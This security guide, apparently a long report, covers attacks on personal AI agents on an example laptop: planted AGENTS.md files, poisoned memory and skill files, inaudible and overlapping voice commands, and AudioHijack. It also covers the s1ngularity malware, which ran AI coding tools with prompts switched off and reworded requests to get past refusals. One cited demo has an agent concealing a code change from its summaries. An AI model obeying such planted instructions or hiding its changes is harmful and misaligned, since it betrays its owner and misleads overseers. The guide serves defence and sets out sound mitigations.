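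These approvals work less well when the agent operates a browser. A request to a file-storage service specifies the file and the recipient, but a mouse click specifies only a button, whose effect depends on the page's code. In LayerX's attack, a prompt to approve clicking "Request feedback" would have been accurate but would not have helped the user. This is another reason to prefer a scoped connection for sensitive actions.

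People also stop reading prompts that appear too often, such as before every page an agent opens. ThaiCERT's *Chrome Extension "Claude" Poses Security Risks* relays a warning from the security company Zenity Labs that users of the "Ask before acting" setting may get used to granting permission without looking at the details. It makes more sense for the agent to ask only before actions that send data out, spend money, delete something or install software.

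The owner of the example laptop can't add these checks to someone else's product, but can keep other extensions away from the agent:

- Use the agent in a separate browser profile with no other extensions. An extension installed in the everyday profile cannot run scripts in that one.
- In every profile, check which extensions can read and change the agent's website, the OpenClaw dashboard and any web page used for chat. An extension on a chat site could send OpenClaw a message from the owner's real account, and the gateway's sender check would accept it.
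- Leave "Ask before acting" on in Claude in Chrome.
- Turn off Dispatch and similar remote features unless they are in regular use. With these features on, an extension on any computer logged in to the account may be able to reach the laptop.

### A planted file in a Downloads folder

A malicious instruction file lasts longer than a forged click, and the user may never open it. Prompt Security's *When Your Repo Starts Talking* criticises the `AGENTS.md` format for having no security model and not separating documentation from privileged instructions. In its demonstration, a developer opened a project and asked GitHub Copilot a routine question. The project's `AGENTS.md` then led Copilot to email internal data to an outside address.

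In October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reported an attempted attack on a real computer. Its three kinds of evidence support different conclusions.

On a customer's machine, Forever's software stopped a coding agent from installing a package known to be malicious. The agent was following an `AGENTS.md` file in the Downloads folder, written to look like ordinary engineering notes. According to Forever, the instructions made the agent rewrite its own configuration, after which it could install malware or give away its login token. Nobody at the customer had put the file there, and nobody knew how it had arrived, so the case isn't evidence that a website delivered it.

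Forever then reproduced the attack in its lab. Browsers can save a file to Downloads without asking, and the website chooses the file's name. Forever's test page saved an `AGENTS.md` file there as the visitor clicked away. When the researchers started OpenAI's Codex in that folder, inside an isolated virtual machine, it followed the attacker's original file and ran the malicious package. Forever says it also reproduced the attack on Claude Code. The tests show that a website can deliver such a file, which is one possible explanation for how the customer's file got there.

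Forever's figures from its customers' computers are the weakest evidence. The company says that about half of its customers run a coding agent in their Downloads folder, and that about a quarter of agent sessions open a real browser. Its customers are companies, so one employee might be enough for a company to be counted. A summary in the same report gives the first figure as the share of companies where employees use coding agents at all. Neither figure measures how often attackers plant such files, and Forever reports only one case.

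Operating systems already block many downloaded programs until the user approves them. A text file gets no such check, because it can't do anything on its own. Forever argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, since both companies' agents are supposed to follow the instructions in the folder where they start. That seems too generous, because browsers and operating systems can label files that came from the internet, and an agent could ask the user before following instructions in a labeled file.

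OpenClaw normally reads its instruction files from its own workspace, so a file saved in Downloads would not automatically become a standing instruction. If the owner asked OpenClaw to tidy that folder, though, the file could still influence the agent as ordinary prompt injection.

### Other ways to plant instructions

Software that a developer installs can write an instruction file too. NVIDIA demonstrated a malicious code library that checked whether Codex was running it and, if so, created an `AGENTS.md`. The file contained instructions for Codex to add a five-minute delay to the developer's program and not to mention the change in its summaries. The delay was harmless, but an attacker could have instructed Codex to add a back door instead.

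Backslash Security showed that a line planted in the instruction file `AGENTS.md` could get a coding agent to collect cloud credentials during an unrelated task, without an approval prompt. Any program that can write to the file could add the line, including a less privileged agent that reads material from strangers. The coding agent's developer has blocked the instruction Backslash used, but Backslash says the agent's safety checks still depend on the mode it is running in.

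Criminals have also used other configuration files that coding tools trust. Google Cloud describes a fake "coding challenge" that it linked to a known group of attackers. The challenge contained a settings file for the Cursor editor that led to the download of malicious code. Security products failed to detect the file for several days after someone first submitted it to VirusTotal.

Preferences that sync from an online account are another route, open to a thief who has taken over that account.

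### How altered files change an agent's behaviour

In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) measured what happens after an attacker changes an agent's files. They ran OpenClaw on a Mac Mini with access to Gmail, local files and the payment service Stripe (in test mode). They tried four language models and designed 12 harmful outcomes, such as emailing the owner's passport scan to an outsider, refunding every recent payment or deleting the agent's workspace.

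Each attack had two phases. The first altered the agent's files, and the second, usually in a new session, made a request that the agent carried out in a harmful way because of the change. In one case, the first phase added a false note to `MEMORY.md` saying that the owner regularly issued refunds in bulk. A later request for "the usual refund pass" led the agent to issue them without asking. In another, the researchers listed their own web address in the owner's profile as a backup location, and the agent uploaded its credentials there when asked to back them up.

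The researchers ran 88 cases on each model, 12 of them with no altered files, and repeated everything five times. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent took the harmful action without asking for confirmation. Success rates, in percent, were:

| What the researchers altered | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26.7 | 36.7 | 25.0 | 10.0 | 24.6 |
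| Memories | 89.2 | 83.3 | 80.8 | 44.2 | 74.4 |
| Identity files | 85.4 | 75.4 | 63.1 | 33.1 | 64.3 |
| Skills | 88.5 | 71.5 | 57.7 | 55.4 | 68.3 |

The identity files include `AGENTS.md`, `SOUL.md` and the owner's profile. Half of the cases in the memories row planted a false claim earlier in the same conversation instead of changing a file.

Three of the four models accepted at least 98% of the attempts to plant a false memory, and Opus 4.6 accepted 75%. This is understandable, because a false memory looks like any other preference an owner might mention. But the researchers sent these requests through Telegram, the channel the owner would use, so the results apply best to an attacker who can already forge the owner's messages. A stranger who can only send an email would probably succeed less often.

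The contrast was sharpest with skills. Opus 4.6 carried out the harmful action in only 3.3% of cases when a skill's written instructions were malicious, but in 100% of cases when the skill contained a malicious program, because it ran the program without reading it. Using a more cautious model therefore gives little protection if the model doesn't check the programs it runs.

The developers have since replaced all four models, so the exact rates are out of date. The researchers designed every attack by hand and tested only one agent. Even so, altered files made every model much less safe, including the most resistant one.

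### Protecting instruction files

Wang and colleagues tested several defences on Sonnet 4.5, the model on which attacks succeeded most often. With safety rules added to `AGENTS.md`, such as confirming before acting on outside services, attacks on memory still succeeded 55% of the time. A skill with a checklist for the agent to go through before each action cut the success rate to 17.5% for false memories and 9.2% for altered identity files, but only to 63.8% for malicious skills, whose programs bypass the checklist. The checklist also did little unless OpenClaw loaded it at the start of each session.

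The researchers then told the agents to wait for the owner's approval before changing their memory or identity files. The share of malicious changes that got through fell from 87% to 5%, averaged over the four models. The share of legitimate changes that got through also fell, from 100% to about 6%, so the agents were not telling the two apart. Some of the blocked legitimate changes would presumably have gone through if an owner had been there to approve them. Because this protection was only an instruction to the model, it would not stop malware from editing the files directly.

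The owner can apply this result better by treating the files differently. `AGENTS.md` and `SOUL.md` seldom need to change, so the owner can keep approved copies and compare them with the current files before starting the agent. `MEMORY.md` changes often, and locking it would make the agent less useful, so the agent could instead save proposed changes for the owner to review once a day. The owner can check these for new addresses, payment habits, backup locations and claims that the owner has already approved something.

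Trusted folders help protect against files that arrive with a download. The owner should start coding agents only in project folders, never in Downloads, and set the browser to ask where to save each file. Before an agent opens a downloaded project, the owner should read through its instruction and settings files. Backslash recommends auditing them as carefully as files that control how software is built. But a folder's contents can change after the owner trusts it. If an agent asks only once whether to trust a project, a library installed a month later can add an `AGENTS.md` that the owner has never seen. The agent should ask again whenever an instruction file is added or changed.

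A digital signature would automate that check. The owner reviews a file and signs it, and the agent refuses any version whose signature doesn't match. The agent would have rejected the file in the Downloads folder, and it would reject a signed file if a library quietly added a line to it. A signature would show only that the owner had signed the contents, not that they were safe, so it wouldn't protect an owner who signs without reading.

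The signing key must also be out of the agent's reach, or an attacker could use a forged command to make the agent sign a new file. A hardware key that requires a fingerprint works well here because instruction files rarely change and the owner is present when they do. Malware running under the owner's account could still alter the agent's program to skip signature checks, unless the program is stored where that account cannot write.

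## Checking that spoken commands come from the user

The microphone on the example laptop picks up every sound in the room, including speech from the owner, a colleague at the next desk, a video in a browser tab, and anyone on a video call played through the speakers. In a café, a stranger can speak a command within range of the microphone without a login or malware.

Speech recognition identifies the words someone said. *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that take in sound, points out that recognizing the words does not establish where the sound came from, whether the speaker was addressing the agent, or whether the speaker has the authority to instruct it.

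### How sound reaches the model

In older voice assistants, a speech recogniser turns sound into text, and a second program acts on the text. In a personal agent, that second program passes the text to a language model.

Many newer models take in sound directly. Software converts the recording into tokens or other numerical features, which the model processes together with any written instructions. This is faster than transcribing the speech first, and it preserves tone of voice and background noise. However, a transcript lets the owner and the runtime check a command before the agent acts, and a model that takes in sound directly may act without producing one. It can also respond to details of the sound that no listener would recognise as words.

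OpenClaw offers both designs. According to OpenClaw's *Talk mode*, its Mac and phone apps recognise speech on the device and send the transcript to the agent after a pause of less than a second. In a browser, the owner can use a model that takes audio directly and passes requests for action to the full agent.

On a Mac, the agent can also wait for a wake word. OpenClaw's *Voice wake (macOS)* describes a recogniser that runs continuously, records whatever follows the wake word and normally sends it after two seconds of silence. OpenClaw adds a line for the model that identifies the computer the words came from but not the person who spoke them. Neither guide describes a check on the speaker's voice.

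A transcript helps only if someone reads it, because the speech recogniser may be compromised. Antipov (2026), in *Вы сказали «привет», а ИИ услышал «переведи $5000»*, reports on a back door in a voice model, triggered by one person's voice. In the headline's example, the victim says "hello" and the model registers an order to transfer $5,000. Two minutes of recorded speech were enough to plant the back door. Checking the speaker's identity would not help, since the voice is the victim's, but the victim could notice the wrong words in the on-screen transcript.

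### Commands that people cannot hear

Attackers could control voice assistants with silent commands long before personal agents existed. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, moved recorded commands up to ultrasonic frequencies, above the limit of human hearing at about 20 kHz. The attack works because a microphone's output is not exactly proportional to the sound that reaches it. To a good approximation,

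output = A·s + B·s²

where s is the incoming sound and A and B depend on the microphone. The squared term creates new tones at the differences between the original ones. If the ultrasound contains tones at 20 and 22 kHz, the output also contains a tone at 2 kHz, which is in the range of speech. The device then filters out the ultrasound as usual, and the recogniser receives what seems to be an ordinary voice.

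"DolphinAttack: Inaudible Voice Commands" describes tests of seven speech recognition systems on 16 device models. Among other things, the inaudible commands made Siri start a video call and switched a phone to airplane mode. The attack required an ultrasonic loudspeaker within 1.75 metres of the device.

*Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (NUIT)*, by Xia, Chen and Xu (2023), removed the need for the attacker to be nearby. The attack uses frequencies between 16 and 22 kHz, which most people barely hear but ordinary loudspeakers can play. An attacker can hide such a signal in a website, an app or a video. The victim's speaker then plays it to the microphone on the same device, or to another device in the room.

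Both studies found that voice recognition did not cover the command itself. Siri accepted its wake phrase only from the person who had trained it, but then took commands from anyone. Six years later, Xia and colleagues knew of no assistant that checked the voice giving the command.

The assistants of that time could do only a limited set of tasks, such as making a call or opening a smart lock. A personal agent accepts any instruction someone can put into words, so a silent command can now do much more damage.

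### Altered recordings

A user might ask an agent to transcribe a meeting or summarise a podcast. In April 2026, Chen, Wang and colleagues showed in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* that an attacker can hijack the model by altering the recording first. Their attack, AudioHijack, does not require the attacker to see or change the user's request, but does require the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can get these if the model's developer publishes them.

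AudioHijack uses the model's weights to calculate small changes to the sound that push the model towards a response the attacker has chosen. It shapes these changes to resemble the natural echo of a room. The researchers tuned each recording against 100 sample requests and tested it on 100 others, so the attacker does not need to guess what the user will ask.

They attacked 13 models that take in sound directly. The target behaviours ranged from refusing the user's request to giving out a phishing link or misusing a tool. Average success rates were between 79% and 96%, depending on the behaviour. One older model, SpeechGPT, resisted the attacks far better than the rest.

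Only three of the 13 models could use tools. The hardest test was making a model read the user's calendar and then email the contents to someone. This worked in 95% of attempts on Ultravox and 83% on Phi-4-Multimodal, but only 59% on Voxtral-Mini, which often prompted the user to confirm before sending the email.

The researchers also tested three commercial voice agents, one from Microsoft and two from Mistral, using recordings they had prepared on related models with published weights. Tool misuse succeeded in 58% of attempts on Microsoft's agent, and in 65% and 41% on Mistral's. They used only recordings that had already worked on their own computers, so an untested recording would probably succeed less often.

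The attack has not been shown to work when the audio is played aloud. Chen and colleagues sent audio files straight to the models and did not test phones, smart speakers or complete agent platforms. Their evidence that people would not notice the changes comes from measuring the signal, not from tests with human listeners.

Simple defences did little. A prompt with examples of such attacks lowered most success rates by less than seven percentage points. Asking the model to compare its response with the user's request caught 28% of attacks. A detector that measured how strongly the model focused on the recording relative to the user's request caught 93%, but only 69% when the attacker adjusted the recording to evade it. The detector also needs access to the model's internal workings, which customers of a closed model don't have.

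### Speaking over the user

*Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu, Li and colleagues, July 2026) studies an attacker who knows nothing about the model's internals and can only make sounds near the device. The user is already talking to the agent, and the attacker's command overlaps with their speech.

The researchers tried ten ways of disguising the command. Two were inaudible, and five sounded like noise or distorted speech. The other three were audible speech that the user might not follow, such as a foreign language, an unfamiliar dialect or very fast talking. Many of the commands began with an imitation status message, so that the agent would treat the command as its next task.

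Researchers generated 2,160 attack recordings covering eight everyday situations and tested them on 11 agents. The attacks succeeded 49% of the time on average, with the highest rate against Gemini 3 Pro (69.10%) and the lowest against Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (26.95%).

The smaller model was not necessarily safer. Without any attack, it carried out 42% of the user's own commands correctly, compared with 93% for Gemini 3 Pro. Dividing each model's attack success rate by the share of ordinary commands it followed correctly gives 64% for the smaller model and 74% for Gemini 3 Pro, much closer than the raw rates. This adjustment is crude, but it suggests that much of the smaller model's apparent resistance came from failing to understand speech.

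An average over ten methods also understates the risk from an attacker who can choose the most effective one. Against Gemini 3 Pro, the best method succeeded 92% of the time, while whispering succeeded only 16% of the time.

### What a recorded tool call proves

Those percentages come from a sandbox with more than 50 simulated tools. When a model called a tool, the test software recorded the call, and another language model judged whether it matched the attacker's command. The record, called a *tool trace*, shows that the model picked up the injected words and followed them. This failure is important for a personal agent because ordinary security software cannot check the model's decision.

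A tool trace does not show that the action would have succeeded on a real device. A bank might require a second factor, the runtime might show an approval prompt, or the agent might not have the tool. One simulated tool removed the limit on bank transfers and another corrupted all of the user's media files. Few real agents have either tool. The judging model can also make mistakes, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

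The researchers therefore also tested a Doubao AI smartphone, a commercial phone with a built-in voice agent. Twenty volunteers from their own laboratory, aged 20 to 40, asked it to check the weather and plan a route while hidden equipment played other commands. Each volunteer did ten trials with each of the three kinds of disguise, for a total of 600 judgments. The phone carried out about 60% of the inaudible commands, and few volunteers noticed anything. They often noticed the noise-like sounds. With foreign or dialect speech, they tended to hear a voice without understanding it.

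In a separate demonstration, the phone texted a link to its live location to the attacker's number. This is much stronger evidence than a tool trace, although it covers only one phone model.

The inaudible commands required a signal generator, an amplifier and an ultrasonic loudspeaker, which would be hard to hide on a café table. At half a metre, the average success rate across all the methods fell from 69% with the loudspeaker directly in front of the device to 28% with it at a right angle. Foreign speech worked from further away, succeeding in 10 of 12 cases in a small test on three models at distances of two to five metres.

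### Near-ultrasound from ordinary loudspeakers

*Sirens' Whisper* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, March 2026) describes an attack that works without special equipment. Like NUIT, it uses near-ultrasound, but it corrects for the way microphones distort the signal, so long, complicated sentences arrive intact. With background noise or speech playing, 2% to 4% of the words in the transcripts were wrong. Performance hardly changed between one and four metres.

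In a listening test, 32 people did no better than chance at telling recordings with the hidden signal from recordings without it. The attack worked on text models that received a transcript and on models that took in sound directly. However, the hidden sentences were *jailbreaks*, which try to make a model answer questions it should refuse. Ling and colleagues expect the method to work for commands too, but did not test whether an agent would use its tools in response.

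### Which attacks matter for the example laptop

| Attack | Knowledge of the model | Distance | Timing | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DolphinAttack | None | Under 1.75 m | When the assistant is listening | Ultrasonic loudspeaker |
| NUIT | None | Any, through the victim's own speaker | When the victim is not using the assistant | A website, app or video |
| AudioHijack | Weights of the model or a close relative | Any | Before the user supplies the recording | A computer with powerful graphics processors |
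| Concurrent speech | None | 0.5 m in many tests, up to 5 m for foreign speech | While the user is talking to the agent | Ordinary loudspeaker, or laboratory equipment for inaudible commands |
| Sirens' Whisper | None of the target, but a similar model for preparing the jailbreak | 1 to 4 m | When the system is recording | Ordinary loudspeaker |

The concurrent-speech study is the most relevant to the laptop, mainly because of its phone test, in which a real agent took real actions on the orders of someone who had no access to the device or the model. Its success rates may not carry over, though, because OpenClaw's Mac app transcribes speech first, and two people talking at once may come out as nonsense. The browser version with a direct audio model is closer to the study's conditions.

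Sirens' Whisper matters for the Mac app because it shows that a hidden sentence can survive transcription. Nobody has used near-ultrasound from an ordinary loudspeaker to make a personal agent misuse its tools, but there is no obvious technical barrier to doing so.

AudioHijack is less of a concern if the laptop's agent uses a closed model and no related model has been published, because the attacker then lacks the weights. The risk is greater if the owner switches to an open model that takes in sound directly. Chen and colleagues name OpenClaw as a possible target, since an agent connected to WhatsApp or Slack may fetch audio files the owner didn't choose.

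The easiest attack, which requires none of this research, is to speak to the agent when the owner has left the room. If wake-word mode is on, anyone who knows the wake word can give the agent an order.

### Known incidents

By early December 2026, the publicly described attacks on voice agents were still researchers' demonstrations. OECD's *Researchers Demonstrate Inaudible Audio Attacks That Hijack AI Voice Assistants* (2026), an entry in the organisation's monitor of AI incidents, describes a demonstration of commands hidden in podcasts, videos and music. Another entry, OECD's *Google Gemini AI Vulnerability Exploited via Malicious Notifications on Android* (2026), concerns a flaw that the security company SafeBreach discovered and Google fixed, although the title suggests a real attack. The Hacker News reports no evidence that criminals used the flaw.

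The lack of incidents is only mildly reassuring. Ling and colleagues note that a spoken command typically gives the user nothing to see before the system acts on it. A victim might blame an unwanted message on a misheard word. But OpenClaw keeps a written record of voice conversations, so its owner can look for commands that nobody remembers giving.

### Separating the voices

Liu and colleagues built a defence against overlapping speech that does not need a stored sample of the owner's voice. It checks whether one person gave the whole command:

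1. A program splits the recording into the loudest voice and whatever else is there.
2. If the second part is loud enough to matter, the program compares the two voices. It turns each into a list of numbers that describes how the speaker sounds, and measures how similar the lists are.
3. If the voices differ, a speech recogniser transcribes the second part.
4. The program blocks the command only if that transcript contains meaningful words, so a cough or a laugh gets through.

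The defence detected up to 96% of attacks, depending on the method. The attackers' average success rate across the ten methods fell from 49% to 14%. The defence worked less well against DolphinAttack, which still succeeded 34% of the time, and against foreign speech, which succeeded 29% of the time.

How often the defence raises false alarms depends on the surroundings. The researchers played 200 harmless commands against each of several background recordings. The defence wrongly blocked at most three commands with each recording from a street, bus, station or park. It blocked 28 (14%) with the cafeteria recording and 70 (35%) with the one from a small meeting room. At those rates, someone who gives an agent 20 commands a day would face about three false alarms a day in the cafeteria and seven in the meeting room. People who get that many are likely to switch the check off.

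Another basic limit is that the method detects a second speaker but does not check that the first is the owner. If a stranger speaks alone while the owner is away, there is no other voice to compare. A recording or good imitation of the owner's voice may also pass. The defence is still a research prototype, and laptop owners can't yet switch it on.

### Recognising the owner's voice

*Speaker verification* compares a voice with a sample the owner recorded earlier. It could stop a stranger from controlling an unattended laptop by voice, provided it checks the whole command and not just the wake word.

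A voice makes a poor password, however, because people reveal it whenever they speak and cannot change it after someone has copied it. An attacker can replay a recording or use software that imitates the owner's voice. Liu and colleagues also found speaker verification unsuitable for their purpose because it works poorly in noise and slows down a live conversation.

The owner can reasonably use a voice check to make the agent ignore the television, visitors and children, but it shouldn't authorise a payment or a shell command. Even a perfect check would not show that the owner understood what they were agreeing to. Wang, Kang and colleagues list who has the authority to give a spoken instruction as one of the field's unsolved problems.

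### Detecting hidden sound

A device can also look for signs of ultrasound. Ultrasound fades faster than ordinary sound as it travels, so microphones on the same device pick it up at noticeably different strengths. The 2023 survey *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* describes a system called EarArray that used this difference to detect 99% of inaudible commands.

Software that relies on a single microphone is less dependable. It has to find traces of the original high-frequency signal, and Ling and colleagues found that two of the three devices they examined had already filtered those out. The hidden command passes through the filter because the microphone has already converted it to ordinary speech frequencies. Manufacturers can fix this more easily than owners can. None of these detectors would stop an audible command in a foreign language.

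### Confirming on the screen

The most reliable defence is to assume that the agent may act on the wrong voice, and to require confirmation by something other than speech before any serious action. The agent could ask for a button press on the laptop, for example, because a person across the room could answer "yes" to a spoken prompt.

The Gemini flaw shows why the confirmation should not be spoken. On Android, Gemini can read out and answer notifications. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reports in *谷歌Gemini语音助理曝漏洞，黑客利用特殊构造通知信息为AI“下毒”* (2026) that an attacker could send a message with a question hidden inside a link, which Gemini did not read aloud. When the user said "Yes" to the harmless part they heard, Gemini could take this as consent to the hidden question. SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications* says that attackers could have controlled smart-home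 devices or started a Zoom call. SafeBreach reported the problem in August 2025, and Google reduced the risk in November by improving the software that screens content for attacks.

Voice recognition would not have caught the attack, because the "Yes" came from the real user, but a screen showing the exact action might have. The one-time approvals described for typed commands would work here too, as long as the runtime always requires them. Voxtral-Mini's request for confirmation before sending an email was useful, but the runtime did not require it, and the altered recording still got past it more than half the time.

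On-screen confirmation makes voice control less convenient, particularly for someone who is driving or cannot easily use a screen. The owner can limit this by letting the agent set timers or play music without asking. The agent should still require on-screen confirmation for any action that would need approval as a typed command, for sharing a location, and for reading out private mail, which anyone nearby can hear.

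Some products already show the user the words before the agent receives them. Anthropic's *How to choose between voice mode and dictation* recommends dictation to people who want to check a request, because the speech appears as editable text in the message box. Anthropic's *Voice dictation* describes a similar feature in Claude Code, where the user holds or taps a key to speak and the words appear in the prompt as the user talks. Showing the text first guards against misheard and injected words, but it doesn't restrict what the agent does after the user presses send.

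### Voice settings for the example laptop

- Turn off the wake word and use push-to-talk, which OpenClaw offers on macOS 26 or later. The Mac then records only while the owner holds down a key. Sounds during those few seconds can still get in, so the owner should read the text on the screen. OpenClaw allows a short delay for corrections after the key comes up.
- Switch off Talk mode after each conversation, on the phone as well as the laptop. On Android it keeps running until someone turns it off or the phone disconnects from the gateway.
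- Use headphones for calls and videos when voice control is on. The laptop's speakers then can't play a stranger's words, or a hidden signal, to its own microphone.
- Require on-screen approval for shell commands, which OpenClaw's usual setup runs without asking.
- In the browser version, keep the `agent-consult` setting, which sends the audio model's tool calls through the gateway's rules. The alternative, `direct-tools`, exists for compatibility with older setups.
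- Process recordings from other people in a session that has no access to mail, files or the shell. If an altered recording does take over the model, it then has no tools to misuse.

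## What an agent adds for an attacker whose malware is already running

Approval prompts and sender checks work best when the attacker does not already control the owner's account on the laptop. Malware running under that account can often click the prompt itself, edit the instruction files and copy the token database. Many security engineers would treat everything on such a computer as compromised.

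### The compromised-device rule

Their reasoning goes back to Microsoft's *10 Immutable Laws of Security*, a 2000 essay by Scott Culp. Under the first law, if an attacker persuades you to run a malicious program, "it's not your computer anymore". A running program can do whatever the person who started it can do. In the essay's examples, the program records keystrokes, changes "will" to "won't" in every document, or installs a back door. Microsoft could not patch this, because it follows from the way computers work.

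The law holds even if the malware has no administrator rights. Johansson (2008), in *Revisiting the 10 Immutable Laws of Security, Part 1*, points out that an ordinary user's files already include bank records, private photos and confidential company documents. Johansson also recalls that some readers dismissed the laws as Microsoft's excuse for not fixing flaws.

Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, applies the same rule to browsers. Its *Chrome Security FAQ* puts malware running under the user's account outside Chrome's *threat model*, the set of attacks its developers commit to stopping. Such malware can replace Chrome's program files, change its settings and read all of the user's data. A check inside Chrome would not stop it, because the malware could alter Chrome to skip the check. Microsoft pays no rewards for reports of such attacks on its Edge browser, as it explains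 in *Browser Security Bugs that Aren't*.

Chromium takes a similar position on Chrome's AI features, which trust whatever the user types or speaks. By that logic, it is not a bug in Chrome if malware types a command into an AI feature, but it may be one if a web page gets the feature to do something harmful.

### Why the size of the loss still matters

The rule helps developers decide which bugs to fix, but it doesn't measure how much damage an infection will do to an owner. Even in the original essay, a program can act only "up to the limits of what you yourself can do", which depend on what the owner keeps on the computer and which accounts the computer can reach.

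Microsoft's *The immutable laws of security* now says that the machine is "not solely your computer anymore". Microsoft has also added a second list, about managing risk, whose first law is to ruin the attacker's return on investment by making attacks cost more and yield less. That advice makes sense only if some compromises are worse than others.

Google has acted on the same idea with Chrome's app-bound encryption and device binding. Both limit what malware on the computer can take away, although Chromium's rule puts that malware out of scope.

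Attackers can also have less than full control. *User Profiles* (2025), a paper on browser security, argues that browser developers should no longer ignore attackers who can reach the user's files, partly because a feature in Chromium browsers gives websites access to the file system. The user has to pick the file or folder first, so a malicious site might be able to change one project folder and do nothing else. If a coding agent reads its instruction file from that folder, the site may be able to do much more by editing that file.

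### Five measures of added gain

To find the added gain, imagine two identical laptops with the same owner, accounts and malware. One has an agent and the other does not. The difference in what the attacker obtains has five parts:

- *Accounts reached*: the services that the attacker can use only because of the agent.
- *Duration*: how much longer the access lasts, including after someone removes the malware.
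- *Effort*: how much time, skill and money the attacker saves.
- *Visibility*: how much harder, or easier, it is for the owner or security software to notice.
- *Operating-system permissions*: functions such as the microphone or screen recording that the agent may use and the malware may not.

Accounts are the easiest to count. Let W be the set of accounts that malware can reach on the laptop with the agent, and N the set it can reach on the laptop without one. The added gain is then

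accounts added = W \ N

which means every account in W that is not also in N.

Suppose the example laptop's browser is logged in to the bank, the shops, mail, calendar, file storage and chat, but the owner uses the employer's code host only through the agent. Malware that copies cookies can already reach every account the browser is logged in to, so the agent exposes two more, the code host and the language model. If the owner otherwise uses mail, calendar, files and chat only on a phone, the agent exposes six more. In the first case, if the malware stays on the laptop until the owner logs in to the code host in a browser, the agent adds only the language model account.

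How much the agent adds for an attacker also depends on how well the owner has protected everything else. If websites bind their cookies to the laptop but the agent still keeps ordinary bearer tokens, a thief who copies files and leaves gets little from the browser and a lot from the agent. Better browser security can therefore increase the extra amount an attacker gains from the agent, even while it reduces the owner's total loss.

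### The example laptop with and without an agent

This comparison assumes the owner is logged in to everything except the code host and the language model in the browser, and has paired a phone with the gateway.

| Measure | Malware without an agent | Malware with the agent | Added gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts: bank and shops | Copies cookies, or operates the open browser | The same | Near zero |
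| Accounts: mail, calendar, file storage, chat | Copies cookies, or logs keys at the next login | Can copy the agent's tokens as well | Near zero while the browser sessions last |
| Accounts: code host | Nothing until the owner logs in on this laptop | Can change every project the employer has | Large |
| Accounts: language model | No key to steal | Can run up charges | Real, but a spending cap limits it |
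| Files and typed passwords | Reads the files and logs the keys | The same, plus any old passwords in transcripts | Near zero |
| Duration | Ends with the malware and the stolen sessions | Refresh tokens and altered instruction files can outlast both | Large for malware that runs only briefly |
| Effort | Needs a rule or program for each kind of data | Can ask the agent in plain language, and read its memory files | Small to moderate |
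| Visibility | A strange program reads private files | A familiar program reads them, but may keep a transcript | Uncertain |
| Operating-system permissions | Needs the user's consent for the microphone or screen on a Mac | May use permissions the agent already has, and the phone's camera and location | Large if the owner has granted them, otherwise near zero |

The last row depends on how the malware uses the agent. If malware running in a Mac's terminal launches an AI tool, both generally use the terminal's permissions, so the tool has no more access than the malware already had. If the malware instead sends a command to an agent that is already running and has its own microphone permission, the malware could gain access it didn't have.

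The near-zero rows also assume that the malware can run undisturbed. A keylogger may need weeks to capture a particular password, because it has to wait for the owner to type it. An infostealer that runs for two minutes can copy the agent's tokens but will probably miss that password.

### The s1ngularity attack

The best field evidence comes from an August 2025 attack on Nx, a popular tool for building software. The attacker obtained the token that Nx's developers used to publish their packages. McCarty (2025), in *Analysing the AI used in the Nx Attack*, counts 19 malicious versions of eight packages, all released within about two hours. Anyone who installed one ran the attacker's program with their own privileges.

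The attack became known as s1ngularity, after the names of the GitHub projects where the stolen data appeared. Google calls the malicious program QuietVault. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) identifies it as the code from the Nx packages, so reports about s1ngularity and QuietVault cover the same attack.

The program used ordinary code to collect environment variables and the victim's tokens for GitHub and npm, a public registry of software packages. It also checked for the command-line AI tools Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the tool with permission prompts switched off and asked it to list files that might contain secrets. The program then published what it had collected under the victim's GitHub account.

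Two security companies analysed the published data. These are the results from Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* and from GitGuardian (2025):

| | Wiz | GitGuardian |
|---|---|---|
| Machines with at least one AI tool | About 50% | 33% |
| Refusals | Almost a quarter of requests to Claude, fewer for Gemini | "Many", with no count |
| Successful searches | Under a quarter of cases | 95 of 366 targeted machines (26%) wrote the file list |
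| Secrets leaked in the whole attack | Over 2,000 | 2,349 |
| Valid secrets in files the AI tools found | Under 100 | No count |

Wiz and GitGuardian used different samples, which may explain why their figures for installed tools differ. Their similar success rates are probably shares of different groups. Wiz found leaked files from 225 users in a sample of over a thousand, so its "under a quarter" seems to be a share of all victims. GitGuardian's 26% is a share of the machines with an AI tool, or about 9% of all 1,079 systems in its data.

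Refusals were only one reason searches failed. GitGuardian attributes the failures mostly to refusals, but Wiz also found tools that had run out of credit, tools with faulty logins, and a default setting that kept almost a quarter of Gemini's searches inside the current project folder. In many other cases the tool searched only Nx's own folder and returned the same 14 or 15 harmless files.

### What the AI tools found

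The AI tools contributed very little. Wiz counted more than 20,000 leaked files from their searches, containing fewer than 100 valid secrets, mostly keys for AI services and cloud platforms. Even if only the AI tools found these secrets, they would account for less than 5% of the total. The attacker had also asked for cryptocurrency wallets, but Wiz did not see any successfully stolen.

Neither company gives the most useful number, which is how many of those secrets an ordinary search of the same disks would have missed. McCarty's tests suggest that it would be small. He obtained four versions of the attacker's request and ran each on an isolated Mac:

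- Claude refused the first version every time. Gemini carried it out and listed 37,810 files.
- Claude accepted a reworded second version and listed 181,071 files. Gemini found nothing on its first attempt and 408,000 files on its next.
- Claude completed the third version in two of ten attempts, and Gemini in none.
- Claude listed 89 files for the fourth version. Gemini's results were inconsistent.

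When Gemini succeeded, it used the operating system's normal file-search command. macOS blocked it from parts of the user's Library folder, as it would have blocked the malware. A few lines of ordinary code could have produced a similar list every time, and an attacker with 181,071 file names still has to work out which ones matter.

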